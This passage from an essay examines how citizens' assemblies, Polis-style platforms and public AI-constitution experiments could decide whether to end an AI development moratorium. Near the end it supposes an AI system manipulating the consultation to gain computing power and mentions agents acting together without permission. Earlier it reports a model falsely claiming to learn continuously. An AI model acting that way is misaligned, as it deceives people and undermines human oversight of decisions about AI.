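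Experiments on public reactions give Lafont's side some support. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson's *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012) reports an experiment in which Swedish school classes made a real decision in different ways. Students considered the decision most legitimate when they voted on it themselves rather than leaving it to representatives or experts. A single vote matters less in a country than in a class, but the result suggests that people value taking part.

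People are more critical of any procedure when they lose. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (2023), Goldberg and Bächtiger showed Germans descriptions of imaginary citizens' forums, and respondents judged a forum more legitimate when they liked its recommendation. Those forums dealt with ordinary policies. Someone who believes that resuming AI development could kill their children, or that a longer pause will deprive them of a cure, would have far more reason to reject a decision made by strangers.

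People also need to know that the assembly exists. Researchers who surveyed British Columbia voters around the 2005 referendum found that those who knew about the citizens' assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they saw its members as people like themselves. Many voters knew almost nothing about the assembly. A government that held an assembly on AI in private, or announced it a week before the vote, would lose most of this benefit.

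### Legitimacy, manipulation and speed

A citizens' assembly has the most legitimacy when it prepares a proposal for a referendum. Its members can spend months on the conditions for resuming AI development, and everyone can then vote on a proposal that politicians and companies did not write. The losing side would have much more reason to accept the result than if the assembly's decision were final, because they would have had a vote and could read why a group of ordinary people reached its conclusion. The United States has no national referendum, but Congress could vote on the assembly's proposal without amending it, although that would not be direct public consent.

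An assembly is hard to corrupt before the lottery, because nobody knows who the members will be. Afterwards, an interested party needs to influence only a few dozen people. Even careless recruiting can compromise the result. In February 2018, Ireland's organisers discovered that an employee of the polling company had filled seven places through personal contacts instead of going from door to door. The seven had joined after the assembly's votes on abortion, so they did not affect those results. In a 100-member assembly voting on AI, seven people could easily decide whether support reached 60%. A referendum would limit the damage, although companies and campaign groups could then advertise to voters.

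The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Almost two years passed between the Irish parliament's decision to hold an assembly and the referendum on abortion. The Swiss assembly sat for only four days, but DemocracyNext advises allowing at least two months for preparation. A short meeting would also leave little time for a subject as difficult as superintelligence. Four to six months for the assembly and another two or three for a referendum campaign would be quick. If a country paused alone with a rival six months behind, it could lose its lead before the votes were counted.

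A permanent assembly would save some of this time. Paris has had one since 2021, which Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues discuss in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. An AI assembly could start work when the moratorium began, replace its members by lottery every year, and already know the subject when the safety finding arrived. But companies would have months to find out who the members were and lobby them, so the final vote should go to a new group or to the whole electorate. Under an international halt that inspectors could verify, there would be time even for the slower Irish method, because no member country would be getting ahead in AI while the others voted.

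## Consulting large numbers of people on digital platforms

A digital platform can collect opinions from thousands of people in a few days, whereas a citizens' assembly needs months to hear from a hundred or so. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software maps where groups agree. Newer systems also use AI models to draft a proposal that participants can criticise and rank. Both kinds are quick enough for a country with only a six-month lead to use. But people usually decide for themselves whether to take part, and the platforms are designed to find common ground, which is different from deciding whether AI development should resume.

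### How Polis scores a statement

The best-known platform is Polis, a free, open-source program dating from 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the method. An organiser posts an open question, such as what people would want to see before AI development resumed. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they cannot reply to them. The software then works in four steps:

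1. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Where someone has not seen a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average vote. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each person becomes a point on a map, close to others who voted in a similar way.
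3. It sorts the points into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.
4. It gives each statement a score for agreement across the groups.

To score a statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with it. The estimate is the group's agree votes plus one, divided by its total votes plus two, so it is one half before anyone has voted. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the score.

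Suppose 1,000 people discuss ending a moratorium, all vote on two statements, and the software sorts them into groups of 700 and 300.

| Statement | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development should resume under the new rules | 94% agree | 14% agree | 70% agree | 0.13 |
| Inspectors must be able to stop any training run within a day | 68% agree | 58% agree | 65% agree | 0.39 |

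The first statement does better on a simple count and would pass a 60% threshold. But Polis gives the second a score almost three times as high, because the smaller group overwhelmingly rejects the first. Small and colleagues chose this score to stop a majority from overriding a minority.

The effect resembles a Swiss double majority, except that Swiss voters know their canton in advance, while Polis works out its groups from the votes and can change them as new participants join. Each group also counts equally in the multiplication, however small, so a group of 50 could block a statement that the other 950 participants supported.

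Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five. An exit condition that required a Polis score of 0.5 would make no sense, because the same opinions could pass or fail depending on how the software divided people.

### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

Taiwan's use of Polis grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied government buildings for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. The government afterwards asked activists for a better way of communicating with young people. Volunteer programmers from the group g0v built vTaiwan, a process that combines Polis with public meetings. It was first tested in August 2015, on the question of how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to *vTaiwan*, a case study by the Computational Democracy Project,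 the organisation behind Polis.

The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook, and close to 2,000 people took part. About 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed around half as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped people who had voted on too few statements, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. Losing more than a third of the participants is tolerable when the aim is to map opinion, but it would be unacceptable in a vote on AI.

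The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber within days, with about twice as many opponents. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that as each side looked for wider support, people began writing about subjects that mattered to both, such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements eventually won almost universal approval, including one that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime and one that drivers should be free to join several fleets.

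Audrey Tang, who was not yet a minister, took the seven statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. On 23 May 2016, about nine months after the consultation began, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus, as Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports. Taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end services that took bookings by app became legal as long as they did not undercut existing fares. But Uber and the government kept fighting over licences and fines, and the company suspended its service in Taiwan for two months in 2017.

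Although Small and colleagues note that participation matched or exceeded what pollsters usually get, the participants were not a random sample. The organisers told participants in a notice on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, that the system was for finding different groups and the opinions they shared, not for counting heads. The groups themselves are open to dispute, since *Sorting a Public?*, an academic re-analysis of the Uber votes and comments, found signs of more varied positions than the algorithm's two camps.

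### Consultations that led nowhere

In March 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online sales of alcohol. Officials, merchants and child-protection groups had been deadlocked on the issue for about four years. Within weeks the participants recommended that buyers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. By late April the government had sent parliament a draft bill. Then a new administration took office and withdrew every pending bill, and this one was never reintroduced. The ride-hailing rules survived the same change of government, perhaps because ministers could change them by regulation.

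By August 2018 vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 cases and claimed that 80% had led to "decisive government action". This was a loose standard, which a bill could meet even if parliament never voted on it. The government did not have to act on any of the results, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Noveck, who studies public participation in lawmaking, reports in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that Hsu later said nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Noveck found a worse record in Madrid, where residents had submitted 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform since 2015 and one had become policy.

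Many accounts also appear to overstate how many people took part in vTaiwan, giving a figure of 200,000. Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, lists 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020 and reports that individual Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people. Even if all 26 cases had drawn 2,300, the total would be under 60,000, with regular users counted several times.

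vTaiwan still exists as a volunteer project without direct government support. Five to seven active contributors run events that average around 50 people, as People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes. Its history is a further reason, after France's climate convention, to write the government's duty to respond into the law that creates a moratorium.

### The afternoon behind Taiwan's fraud law

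Taiwan's 2024 assembly, which Tang describes as a response to scam advertisements, had a clearer follow-up. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* shows that the organisers followed the model of a deliberative poll and used video software from Stanford rather than Polis. The 447 participants met for one afternoon, on 23 March. Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July that year, according to Tseng and Yang in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*.

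The act requires large advertising platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements and to tell the authorities which people or organizations commissioned and paid for them, according to the legal publisher Chambers. In 2025 the ministry fined Meta a total of NT$16 million (about US$533,000) for breaking the act, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

It is harder to say how much the assembly contributed. Its official subject was how platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information, and scam advertising was not among its four discussion topics. In its report, the ministry says only that the results "correspond to" a draft act that the cabinet had recently released. In December 2024, more than four months after the act took effect, vTaiwan's volunteers held their own event on it because they believed that legislators had given too little attention to human rights.

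After the discussion, 85.3% of survey participants agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. People often agree with two statements that sound reasonable but cannot both be carried out, and only making them choose shows which they prefer.

Discussion also made participants more cautious. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points, to 55.6%. Participants also considered a measure similar to a small moratorium, which would suspend any AI system that broke information standards until someone had reviewed and corrected it. Support for this measure fell from 90.4% to 83.5%. A platform that only collected votes, with no briefing or experts, would have recorded the higher figures from before the discussion.

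The ministry invited people at random, but the participants were not typical of the population. It sent 200,000 text messages and received only 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. Although the ministry balanced the participants by age, sex and region, about 88% of them had been to college or graduate school.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can find the most widely supported statement among those people have already written, but it cannot write a better one. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to write statements that more people would support. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and equal discussion can lead people to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom,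 on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

People worked in groups of about five, and each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants then ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The first model used the criticisms to write new versions, which the participants also ranked. A full round took about 15 minutes.

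To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This was a modest lead over beginners, as the mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus. Revising the statement after criticism made a larger difference. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first version 64% to 68% of the time, and a further experiment showed that this was not just because they saw it later.

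Members of a group also moved towards a common position, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts, and they got similar results with a demographically representative British sample. Support for the majority's view tended to grow, although the revised statements prominently included the minority's criticisms.

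*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, considers whether the method could work for very large groups. In principle it could, because a model can read thousands of opinions and predict thousands of rankings. The essay acknowledges that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and that participants may not trust a process they don't understand. In a group of five, everyone can check the result by ranking the drafts, but a government that relied on predicted rankings for a whole country would be treating a prediction that people would consent as their actual consent.

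Organisers have since used language models in real consultations, mostly for summarising. California's state government runs Engaged California, a platform that first asked residents about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires and then about AI's effects on work. vTaiwan's volunteers use chatbots to summarise what each opinion group believes, then ask participants to vote on whether the summary is accurate. This check is necessary because models can distort what people write. At one event, the volunteers used a model to remove offensive wording from comments, and it replaced a Chinese word for "driver", which can also mean someone who withdraws cash for fraudsters, with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters".

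### What people would let AI do

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, has asked people around the world how far they would trust AI in democratic decisions. It runs a series of online consultations called Global Dialogues, in which people give their own views and vote on other people's. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

Half of respondents (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they made community decisions themselves, and only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Many (38%) would use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground that an AI had identified. Even when asked to assume that AI decided more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

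The Project warns that the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. The survey averaged 16 participants per country, too few to show what any one nation thinks. Young people who use the internet a lot are probably more comfortable with AI than most, yet even they would rarely let an AI's account of common ground become policy. A government that ended a moratorium based on an AI-written consensus should expect many people to reject the decision.

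### The argument over starting with chatbots

Landemore, who would start with chatbots because time may be short, accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy. Her plan has three tiers, and each can replace the one before it:

- Within months, AI models would ask people everywhere what they want AI to do and what it should never do, then draft a short statement that most could accept. The draft could report regional differences instead of averaging them away.
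- People would next discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
- The citizens' assemblies and referendums that she would prefer would come last, and could confirm, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

The first tier would run on products that people already use. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Gemini and Meta AI each had about a billion monthly users. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's model Claude across 159 countries.

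In a concession to her critics, Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She also admits that participants could not see how a model had turned their answers into a text, and that a few companies would control the models. She replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This argument works for a declaration of principles, but much less well for a decision that may be irreversible.

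A more practical problem with using her plan as an exit condition is that companies that would profit from resuming would be asking their own customers for permission. The consultation would also miss people who avoid AI, who are presumably more likely to want the pause to continue, and nearly everyone in mainland China, where none of the three chatbots is officially available. Landemore wants governments and the United Nations to take over by the third tier, but a consent test would need an independent body in charge from the start.

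Landemore's argument from urgency also depends on AI development continuing while people deliberate. A verified international halt would leave time for the slower tiers, so her argument is strongest for a country pausing alone, or for settling the terms of a pause before it begins.

Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that public bodies are ready to run such consultations. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (May 2026), Weinberg argues that the tools exist but governments lack the staff, purchasing rules, auditors and laws to control them. Governments depend on private suppliers and often give up the right to inspect the algorithms. There are international norms for monitoring voting technology, but none for AI that summarises public opinion.

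Weinberg worries mainly that the summaries drop unusual views and understate disagreement. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which describe harm to one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary that lists those 200 under "community impact". Newer models may do better, but nobody could tell without an audit. In a consultation on AI, a summary could obscure comments from people who had noticed a flaw in the safety finding.

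He is optimistic about what AI could do for deliberation if governments invested in oversight. Among other things, he wants organisers to return each summary to participants for correction before any official sees it, and regulators to disqualify tools that lose minority views more often than human summarisers do. Both demands are modest, and a moratorium would give governments time to meet them.

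### Shared statements and a contested choice

Polis works best with an open question that lets participants raise whatever matters to them. Small and colleagues write that specific yes-or-no questions are "inappropriate for the method", so Polis is poorly suited to asking "Should AI development resume?"

A consultation can instead produce agreement on a different question from the one it posed, as happened in Taiwan. More than 10,000 people used Join, a government petition platform that also uses Polis, to vote on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. They split into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too lenient. The statements that won agreement across all three groups were about preventing the crimes, for example by fitting cars with alcohol locks, rather than about caning. MIT Technology Review took this as a sign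 that people had decided caning was the wrong question. That may be so, but the consultation did not show whether the public supported caning.

The same thing could happen with AI. Supporters and opponents of resuming development might all agree that inspectors must be able to stop a training run. Supporters would see this as a condition of going ahead. Opponents might want it as a precaution in case they lost, while still hoping to keep the ban. An official who counted their agreement as consent to resume would misread it.

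The anthropologist Janet Connor objects to the word "consensus". In *Computing consensus* (2026), she argues that Polis and similar tools produce "illusions of consensus", because they identify patterns in the votes of people who have never had to work anything out together. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because it found no meaningful connection between the statements the tool had identified as shared. One association's experience proves little, and in the Uber case officials found the shared statements useful in negotiations. But Connor is right that people can approve the same statement without having reached an agreement.

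### What a platform could contribute to a consent test

Self-selection is the biggest threat to a platform's legitimacy, and adding participants does not fix it. Suppose 40% of the public want to resume AI development, 60% want to keep the pause, and those who want to resume are three times as likely to log on. About 67% of participants will then favour resuming, whether a thousand people take part or ten million, though the larger number would make the wrong result look more convincing. Organisers could invite a random sample instead, but Taiwan's reply rate suggests that those who accepted would still be unrepresentative.

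Platforms are also fairly easy to manipulate. Fake accounts are the obvious danger, but organisers also have a lot of influence because they word the opening question, usually supply the first few statements and decide which later ones to remove. Polis is at least open source, so outsiders who have the voting data can rerun its calculations. They couldn't check a company's private language model in the same way, which is a good reason not to use AI developers' systems in decisions about those developers.

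Platforms' main strength is speed. The alcohol consultation produced a draft bill less than two months after its first comments, and the groups in the ride-hailing consultation formed within days. The ride-hailing case took nine months, but most of that time went on meetings, negotiation and government decisions, which faster software would not have shortened.

A platform is most useful early in a moratorium, while experts are still working on the safety finding. Participants could propose conditions for resuming, and the organisers could publish those that both sides supported, along with any important ones that only a minority wanted. An assembly or a legislature could then turn these conditions into a proposal and put it to a referendum or a poll of a random sample, so that people who had never used the platform could still vote against it.

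## What experiments in publicly written rules for AI models show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how AI models should behave and used some of the answers in their rules. These experiments tested in practice whether public opinion can shape an AI system. But the participants were choosing rules for chatbots, and neither company asked them whether it should build more powerful models.

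A model constitution is a list of principles that a developer uses in training to shape a model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, an AI model picks which of two replies to a prompt better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the choices of paid workers who rate replies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* gives a similar reason for trying the method, which is that ordinary people can help write the principles.

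### From statements to principles

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked a sample of Americans to help write rules for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and is unusually open about how many decisions the organisers made themselves.

| Step | Result | What the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region | Whom to screen out |
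| Examples | 21 statements to start the voting | Which examples to write |
| Voting | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | How many votes people had to cast before adding a statement (normally 30) |
| Moderation | 275 statements left | Which statements to delete or rewrite |
| Selection | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas | Where to set the cut-off |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Which statements meant the same thing, and how to phrase them |
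| Training | Two models, identical except for their constitutions | Whether some principles should count for more (they did not) |
| Evaluation | Tests of ability, bias and political views, plus human ratings | Which tests to run |

The organisers accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced too many unusable answers. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of a product never discuss it. A vote on resuming AI development could not exclude citizens for lack of interest in it.

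Huang and colleagues also think the 21 examples had little effect on the result. At least nine of the examples reappear almost word for word in the final constitution, including five that the organisers had based on Anthropic's principles. Participants might have written much the same rules without them, since few people want a threatening chatbot. The examples could matter more on a controversial subject.

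The organisers chose among the 275 statements using Polis's score for agreement across opinion groups. They stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, and they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which takes roughly 85% support in each of the two groups that Polis found. The statements that failed included one that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution therefore has no rule for this conflict, which divided the participants.

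*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The cut-off partly answers this objection, because no statement could pass if fewer than 72% of either group accepted it. But it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups.

Rewording changed the meaning of some statements. Participants had written that AI should never control humans. In the final principle, this became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The training method needed instructions in that form, but choosing the better of two replies is a much weaker requirement than an absolute ban.

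The paper reports 1,002 participants, but the two opinion groups contain 708 and 386 people, or 1,094 in total. The unexplained difference of 92 people hardly matters for principles that nearly everyone supported, but a discrepancy of that size could decide a close vote on ending a moratorium.

### How the public's version differed from the company's

Huang and colleagues found that about half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour. The company's version included some cautions that the public's lacked, such as avoiding medical advice and anything unsuitable for children.

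The two sets of principles also differ on the dangers of AI itself. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles are mostly about threats to humanity or an AI system's own desires, identity and power, while only a few of the public's 75 are. Merging exaggerated this difference, because the organisers combined five of the public's statements about AI ruling, threatening or eradicating humans into two, so that no idea would carry extra weight, but Anthropic's list kept its repetitions.

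To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the company's scored 72.4% and 85.2%. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but the company's model was slightly ahead on harmlessness, by a margin that was barely statistically significant.

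The two models clearly differed in some replies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the company's model declined to give a view. This fits the public's preference for facts and objectivity. Another of the public's principles, which favoured replies that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", seems to have led the public's model to make a false claim. Asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as learning continuously. The company's model correctly replied that its knowledge did not change after training. Participants had also asked for truthfulness, but nobody had decided which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

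These comparisons show that changing the rules changed the model, but they don't show how closely the model followed the rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. If the public agreed to resume AI development on the condition that new systems obeyed certain rules, inspectors would need a reliable way to check whether they did.

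### What OpenAI asked and what it did with the answers

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, and said the results would not be binding. It also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on public consultations called alignment assemblies, which *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes as a pilot. By early 2025 OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people on its Model Spec, the document that defines how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

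OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where the best reply was a matter of opinion, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared replies two at a time, as it did in a later study, random choices would have matched the model's half the time, so 80% is a fairly strong result. But it measures agreement with the model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading, so some of the agreement probably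 reflects that training.

Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted new rules. In the other, a reasoning model drafted the rules and tested whether each would improve agreement. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, which was that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered proposals from both methods and were less likely to accept changes to the highest-priority rules.

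One change OpenAI adopted made clear that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as it does not exploit particular people or groups. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording, and the new rule reads more like a clarification than a change of policy. OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this to do more research and product work first.

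OpenAI had reasonable grounds for both decisions. Participants had judged single replies, and the study had not required them to consider the possible effects of a campaign sending millions of personalised messages. But a company with the same discretion could also set aside popular requests for bad reasons. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

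Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released some of the study's data in *CoVal* (January 2026) as about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts. In tests on new replies, the criteria predicted a little over 60% of individual preferences and about three-quarters of the comparisons in the group's combined ranking. So a summary of public opinion can describe a group fairly well and still be wrong about many of its members. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria as a research tool and stress that they represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

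Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described studies like this one as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. This is a large claim, given that the document also calls such studies feedback. Both 2026 publications present public input as something for the company to learn from, not a decision it must obey.

### How much power the companies gave away

The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this difference. It ranks arrangements by how much power an authority, such as a company or government, transfers to a democratic process. The right-hand column below applies each level to the end of a moratorium.

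| Level | What the democratic process does | How a moratorium would end |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The government decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority | The government consults the public, then decides as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a decision that stands unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance | The public's answer stands unless the government uses a stated veto |
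| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The government must follow the public's answer |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met | A safety finding triggers a binding public vote |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such decisions take place | Citizens can change the procedure as well as vote |

Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiment as arguably a step from L0 to L1. Anthropic trained a research model on all 75 principles, but used only one of them, on disability rights, to train a released model. The experiment could have reached L2 if Anthropic had published in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 study also fits the definition of L1, because OpenAI's own reviewers chose which changes to make. Ovadya and colleagues also put Meta's forums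 on AI at L1.

Companies can give away more power than this. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay on Meta's platforms, which the framework rates as L4. But the board's advice on wider policy is only L1, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

A no vote in a public consent test has to be binding. A government could reasonably keep the power to prolong a pause after a yes vote, for example if new evidence of danger appeared. But if it could also resume development after a no vote, public consent would not be a condition. It would also be valuable to trigger the vote automatically, so that officials could not avoid an unwelcome result by never holding one.

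Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process can commit an authority to a badly made decision. Anthropic's experiment would have been a weak basis for a binding decision about anything serious. Anthropic screened out people who did not follow AI, did not let participants discuss the statements with one another, and left the hardest conflicts unresolved. A government should fix such problems before making a result binding.

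### From rules of behaviour to permission to build

Neither experiment is evidence that the public consents to more powerful AI, because people can want good rules for AI models without wanting anyone to build more powerful ones. For example, the 30% of Americans who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI could still have sensible views on how an existing chatbot should talk to children.

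Anthropic's process could hardly have recorded an objection to building AI. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability. By the same reasoning, they would have had to remove a statement that Anthropic should stop training more powerful models, because no model can put that into effect by choosing between two replies.

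The level of agreement in Anthropic's experiment is also a poor guide to how people would vote on resuming development. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. Participation may do so for questions about honesty and good manners, but a decision to resume AI development would set people's fear of catastrophe against their hope of cures and their worries about China. Voters could not avoid that conflict by dropping the statements that divided them.

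The experiments are more encouraging about speed, although neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI reports how long the work took. OpenAI based its prompts on the February 2025 version of the Model Spec and announced its results in late August, so the study probably took no more than six and a half months. Participants in Anthropic's experiment cast an average of about 38 votes each, which an online panel could complete within days. Moderating, merging and reviewing the statements presumably took longer. A consultation on the conditions for resuming development would not require training a model, so a few weeks seems possible, but nobody has tested that timetable on such a contested subject.

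Using public input to set conditions is the part of these experiments that best applies to resuming AI development. For example, a rule that an AI system must never try to control people could become one of the requirements experts check before making a safety finding. The public would still have to decide separately whether meeting those requirements was enough.

### Whether these experiments do more good than harm

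Critics can argue that the companies gain legitimacy they have not earned. Anthropic told participants in its instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but that part was small, amounting to one principle in a released model. The companies chose the questions and could discard any answer they disliked, yet they could still tell customers and legislators that the public had helped write the rules.

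Companies also have reasons to consult the public other than sharing power. Ovadya and colleagues want the public to have more power, but their tool for advising companies lists less criticism and more favourable regulation among the possible benefits. Near the end of a moratorium, a developer could present several years of friendly consultations as proof that the public was ready for development to resume, and legislators who had never seen the original questions might believe it.

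The researchers recognised some of this danger. Huang and colleagues wrote that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is governed, and that it could do harm by distracting from those decisions or by seeming a suitable way to make them. OpenAI conceded that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. These warnings appear near the end of long research write-ups, where few legislators will look.

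However, these experiments let organisers make and discover mistakes while setting rules for chatbots, when much less is at stake than in a vote on superintelligence. Anthropic's experiment exposed an overconfident assumption about recruitment, a discrepancy in the number of participants and a popular principle with an unwelcome effect. Outsiders can find such problems because the organisers published the anonymised votes and the code they used to create the constitution. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies can try new methods faster than governments, and that attempting too much at once can backfire.

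This is a good argument for practising, but AI companies do not have to run the trials. During a moratorium, an independent body could hold a trial on a question that divides people, include those who never follow AI news, and ask participants to approve the final text. It could also publish in advance what would happen to each possible answer. A developer that agreed to be bound by the result on a limited question, such as whether its chatbot may write tailored political messages, would give up more power than either company did in these experiments.

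## Protecting the consultation from manipulation

A vote on ending a moratorium would decide whether some of the world's richest companies could resume their most important work, so many people would try to influence it. Much of this influence would be legitimate. A company that advertises the cures AI might bring is taking part in the debate, and so is a campaign group that publicises an accident. But it is manipulation to submit false answers or to leave the best argument for one side out of the briefing.

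### Who would want a different answer

An AI company in the lead would probably want to resume, while one that was behind when the moratorium began might prefer a longer halt so it could catch up. Governments would be divided too. A country outside the moratorium would benefit if its rivals stayed in it, and a member country that expected to win a race might want the halt to end. Campaigners on both sides would believe they were saving lives, which can make people less scrupulous.

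An AI system might also have a reason to influence the consultation if training gave it goals that it could pursue better with more computing power. There is no known case of this, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that more than a thousand agents could act together without permission. Organisers should therefore not let AI systems count votes or delete comments unless people can check the work.

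### What campaign money achieved in 2026

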